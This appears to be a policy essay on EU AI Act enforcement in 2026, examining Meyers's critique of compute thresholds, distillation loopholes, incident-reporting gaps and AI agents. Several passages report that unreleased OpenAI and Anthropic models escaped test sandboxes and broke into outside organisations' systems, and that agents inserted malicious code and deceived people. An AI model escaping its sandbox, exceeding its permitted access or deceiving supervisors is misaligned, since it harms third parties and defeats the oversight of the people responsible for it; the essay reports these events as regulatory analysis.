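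The AI Office is also small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff, although the EU was expanding the office as the powers took effect. By October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement. These limits seem to further strengthen Meyers's point that companies know more than regulators.

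Meanwhile, the EU was amending the Act. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to reduce the law's burden (Niestadt 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose AI models. Meyers had predicted in 2025 that reform might cut reporting but would leave the law's substantive demands in place, and he was largely right about general-purpose AI models.

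The main change for model providers is in supervision. According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Office Gains Supervisory Power Over General-Purpose AI*, the May deal clarified that the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the model, with exceptions for national authorities in areas such as law enforcement and border management. This should reduce the overlap between authorities that Meyers complained about. His co-author Schnurr (2025), in *The digital omnibus*, welcomed the plan to centralise more enforcement in the AI Office and thought it reasonable to delay the rules for high-risk systems because companies still had little guidance.

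### The escaped agents and the research exclusion

The first serious test of the new powers came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their *sandbox* (an isolated testing environment) without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had signed the Code, and the incidents involved cyberattacks and loss of control, two of the four risks that it requires them to consider.

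By early September, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the requests covered security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This shows a limit to Meyers's argument, because the companies knew more than the regulator but did not share enough of that knowledge through voluntary cooperation alone.

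On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters relayed the story. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

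The Commission may not have the legal power to punish either company, because the Act excludes research and testing before release. Scannell argued that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both statements from a Euronews report, along with the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

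The Commission has also told MLex that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market. This is hard to reconcile with the official's position. If internal use is enough, the Act could apply during testing whether or not the model escaped.

The virus comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains one. A company normally places a product on the market by supplying it to somebody, and neither company supplied these models to the organisations the models attacked. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That may help the Commission, though the wording fits a planned trial better than an accident. The duty to assess risks from a model's development might also help, but probably not if the company never released the model that escaped.

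Scannell's reading of the text is therefore better, but it leaves a bad gap in the law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, said that lawmakers would need to update it if the exclusion went that far. He also told MLex that the Commission's plan to judge incidents case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". Meyers had asked for similar clarity on behalf of investors, whereas Lagodinsky wants to be sure that the law covers dangerous models before they are released.

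Meyers does not appear to have published anything in 2026 about the final Code, the Omnibus or these investigations. CERRE lists his press appearances that January and February on topics including Europe's dependence on American technology and a proposed social media ban.

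## Meyers's 2025 case against computing thresholds and fixed roles

Meyers's most detailed criticism of the rules for general-purpose AI models is in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a CERRE paper of November 2025. He wrote it with Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at Regensburg, and Pierre Larouche, a law professor in Montréal. Amazon, Microsoft, the IT company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT supported the project or gave input. Amazon and Microsoft have an interest in the subject because both run platforms that offer other companies' models to business customers. The paper does not obviously favour them on this point, since Meyers and his co-authors thought it would be strange to regulate a pure repository such as Hugging Face in the same way as a commercial platform.

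### Neutrality between technologies and between value chains

*Technological neutrality* is the principle that a law should not favour one technology over another. Meyers and colleagues support it because they think products that do the same job should face the same rules, and customers should decide which technology wins. They add that legislatures lack the time to rewrite a law every six months, so it has to remain workable as technology changes. The Act's definition of an AI system does well by this standard, because it covers any machine that infers outputs from inputs, whether its makers wrote the logic by hand or trained it on data.

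Meyers and his co-authors extend the principle to the value chain, where they think the AI Act could repeat a mistake from EU telecoms law. A 2002 law defined a communications service as one that mainly carries signals over a network. This definition fit ordinary phone companies well but excluded many internet calling services that did the same job, and the two industries argued about the unequal treatment until a later law removed it. The AI Act assumes a line running from model provider to system provider to deployer, but in practice one product may draw on several models and choose between them for each request.

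They accept that neutrality has limits. General rules can be harder for small firms to apply, and a law may use a technical criterion if it is a reasonable proxy for risk. Their case against a computing threshold therefore depends on how well computing power tracks risk, not merely on the threshold's lack of neutrality.

### Three lines drawn in computing power

The Act does not say how much training makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission gave a figure in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind companies but guide the Commission's enforcement. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm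 Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because its smaller reference models came from academics and other non-commercial researchers, whom it did not consider typical of the companies the Act is meant to cover.

This threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall outside the rules because it does only one thing. A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if it is unusually capable.

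The Commission's examples show how rough the measure is. For many language models, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). One example model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the compute threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, just above it. The Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality, a test the first model would pass and the second would fail.

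The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk has more legal force, because it creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut. According to the European Commission, the stricter duties still apply while it considers the provider's arguments. A provider can't avoid those duties by citing its safeguards, since the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

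Under the third threshold, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this level.

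The threshold of one third of the original model's computing power is very high for the largest models. If the original took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a firm could use another 1.1 × 10^25 to change it and stay below the threshold. A company that used the same amount to train a new model would be in the systemic-risk tier. The rule makes sense for ordinary customisation, which would otherwise bring thousands of small firms under duties they couldn't meet. It is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little computing power.

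### How a distilled model stays below the threshold

A threshold can wrongly put a harmless model in the stricter tier (a *false positive*) or leave a dangerous one out (a *false negative*). Meyers and his co-authors infer that lawmakers feared false negatives more, since the Act makes it easier for the Commission to add a model than for a provider to remove one. They think concern about Europe's competitiveness has since shifted attention towards false positives.

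Their best example of a false negative is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student can come close to the teacher's performance at a fraction of the cost, especially on narrower tasks. Some invented figures show what this does to the threshold:

- A teacher with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.
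- A student with 8 billion parameters and the same number of tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The teacher model is well above the 10^25 threshold, and the student model is at about one-fourteenth of it. If the student has learned something dangerous from the teacher, the threshold won't cover it.

The Commission's counting rules close part of this gap. A developer that trains on synthetic data (model-generated text or other material) must count the computing power used to produce it, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. If the teacher wrote one trillion of the student's tokens, that adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the student to about 1.5 × 10^24, still far below the threshold. Discarded samples also count, so if the developer kept only one token in ten, the total would rise to 8.7 × 10^24,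 close to the threshold.

The computing power used to train the teacher model, by far the largest item, does not count. A firm that buys a closed model's outputs usually doesn't know how many parameters the model has, yet the Commission expects the firm's estimate to be accurate to within 30 per cent.

If the original provider distils its own model, the European Commission treats the result as part of the same model, so the stricter duties carry over. Meyers and colleagues note that this doesn't apply when another company does the distilling. It is unclear whether training a separate student counts as "modifying" the teacher, though the answer wouldn't matter in the example, because the student used only 2 per cent of the teacher's compute. The Commission could still place the student in the stricter tier by a separate decision, but it would first have to notice the model, and the duties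 would start only then.

The paper's broader claim, that AI companies are moving away from scale, is less convincing as an argument against the threshold. The alternatives it lists include reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. But the Commission counts all computing power that directly changes a model's parameters, so reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold just as earlier training does. Techniques that improve a model's answers after release are a better example, because the law counts only computing power used before deployment.

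### Is there a better measure?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, made the case for compute thresholds in 2024. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, a pattern known as *scaling laws*. More capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if the models pursue the wrong goals. A company can estimate the computing power before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use compute as a first filter for models that regulators should examine more closely. They accepted that this filter would become less useful if scaling laws stopped holding.

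Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Distillation supports her argument. But a threshold used as a filter doesn't have to be accurate about every model if somebody examines the models it catches and keeps looking for those it misses. Hooker's criticism is strongest if regulators treat the threshold as final, and the Act already lets the Commission depart from it in either direction.

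Meyers and his co-authors suggest the number of users as another measure. It is technologically neutral, and they think it is easier to measure and harder to game. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Act also permits thresholds that take account of how many people a model may affect. Researchers working for the Commission have since studied the idea as "reach", which CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes as the number of people who directly interact with a model.

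User numbers are a sensible measure of some risks, since a biased model does more harm if a hundred million people rely on it. But they are a poor measure of the risks that worry AI safety researchers most, because one person could use a model to plan a cyberattack. A model also has no public users before release, so a threshold based on users would have missed the unreleased models that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026. Meyers's 2025 paper does acknowledge that every measure has shortcomings, and it recommends user numbers mainly where the concern is how many people are exposed.

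Their longer-term answer is better. They want the AI Office to rely less on simple numbers and more on direct evaluation of each model's risks as it gains experience. They expected the number of models in the tier to remain manageable, but that looks less certain now. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and the AI Office has few people to evaluate them.

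Direct evaluation is also hard to reconcile with the predictability that Meyers wants for investors. A compute threshold is crude, but a company can work out whether a model will exceed it before paying to train it. If the tier depended on test results, the company would find out much later. The obvious compromise is to keep the threshold as a trigger for notifying the Commission and use evaluations to decide which models stay in the tier. Heim and Koessler proposed something close to this, and the existing law is closer to it than the CERRE paper's criticism suggests.

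Governments have been more concerned with false positives. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission could make the change itself but had not committed to one by April 2026. A higher threshold would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also miss more distilled models that are capable but fall below it, so no single number can correct both false positives and false negatives.

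### Incidents that nobody has to report

The threshold matters more because so many duties depend on it. According to Meyers and colleagues, the provider of a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk tier has no specific duty to monitor the model after release or to report serious incidents, even fatal ones. If the product built on the model is not high-risk, only the product's provider has to tell the authorities, under general product-safety law, when it has reason to believe there is a danger.

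Suppose a small firm builds a homework chatbot on the 8-billion-parameter student model and discovers that the chatbot sometimes encourages children to harm themselves. The firm may have to inform a national authority. The Act does not require the firm to tell the model's developer, and if the developer found out, it would not have to file an incident report. Fifty other firms could be using the same model without knowing about the problem.

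The stricter tier also has a gap, because its providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office but the Act does not specifically require them to warn the firms that use their models. This gap is probably narrower than the authors suggest. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must keep their documentation for those firms up to date, and a serious known flaw surely belongs in it. Still, updating a technical document is a slow way to warn firms about an urgent problem.

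Meyers and his two co-authors propose "accountability across the value chain". Before a product goes on sale, they would keep one firm mainly responsible, so that several firms don't repeat the same checks. Afterwards, every firm would have to make sure that it and all the others had the information they needed to deal with an incident. The AI Office could publish guidance on what to share. The authors also want industry to build a common incident database, modelled on the systems that track software vulnerabilities and aviation safety problems. Firms would need protection for trade secrets, time to fix a flaw before it is published, and assurance that sharing safety information with a competitor won't break antitrust law.

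The database is a good idea, and the authors add that the Commission could step in if industry fails to create one. Shared accountability is harder to enforce. If everybody has a duty to pass on a warning, each firm can assume that another has done it, and the authors note that the Act doesn't specify what happens to a firm that withholds information. Requiring every model provider to report serious incidents and warn its customers would be simpler. This would assign a duty to a fixed role, which the authors generally want to avoid after release, but they allow exceptions where a firm has a special responsibility.

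Progress on the existing duties has been slow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk in November 2025. The timeline runs into 2026 but still lists the final guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk systems as unpublished.

### AI agents

An AI agent plans its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a company's software. It is a complete system, so the rules for models don't directly cover it. The rules for systems classify them by purpose, but an agent may not have a fixed one. The same agent could organise meetings and screen job applicants, and only the second task is high-risk under the Act. The Act has a category for general-purpose AI *systems*, but Meyers and his co-authors point out that few provisions apply to it.

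They add that much of an agent's risk comes from the deployer, which decides what the agent may access and what it should achieve, while the Act puts most duties on the provider. Training compute doesn't measure this risk, because the same model is far more dangerous with access to a bank's payment system than without it.

For now, they recommend that regulators watch how well contracts, market incentives and existing duties control the risks, and write more detailed guidance once they know what works. In one passage they go further, writing that regulators would have to "abandon ex ante risk assessment" (assessment before the harm occurs) for agents and try to align them with human values. This goes too far, because a developer can test whether an agent breaks out of a sandbox or lies to its supervisors, even though nobody can foresee everything it will do.

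The events of 2026 make the advice to wait harder to defend. Uuk reported in October that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had pointed to agents that escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems during tests, so a remedy that relies mainly on what firms learn after release comes too late for such cases.

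### Regulation and innovation

In the IE University paper *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI*, Meyers concludes that regulation is not the main cause of Europe's weak record in technology. Europe began falling behind the US in productivity in the 2000s, before its first major digital laws, and many developed countries with lighter rules have done no better. He also cites a study from when Britain was still in the EU, which found that American-owned firms there used information technology better than local firms did under the same rules. This suggests that management and company culture matter more than regulation.

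This evidence is good on the long-term gap but less informative about the AI Act. A comparison of firms under the same rules can't show how much those rules burden all of them. A law could also make Europe's next problem worse without having caused the old ones. Meyers allows for this, since he thinks regulation can hinder innovation or drive it abroad, sometimes by accident. It can also help innovation by building trust or settling a standard that companies can't agree on. Or it can redirect innovation, as the Act does by putting its heaviest duties on risky uses and leaving most others alone.

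He therefore argues against radical deregulation, which he says would penalise companies that have already paid to meet EU standards and make investors doubt that any future rule would last. He would start by removing overlaps and inconsistencies, and he wants a single European authority to enforce the AI Act and related digital laws. The paper's conclusion calls for "social democratic guardrails on AI", partly because European customers need to trust the technology before they will use it, an argument he also made in 2023.

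Meyers also expects that Europe will probably need more regulation as agents become common. He mentions agents that learn from experience, sign contracts and "steer" their users, and the laws he has in mind range "from consumer protection to competition". He doesn't mention agents that escape human control, so he is not calling for stricter safety rules at AI labs.
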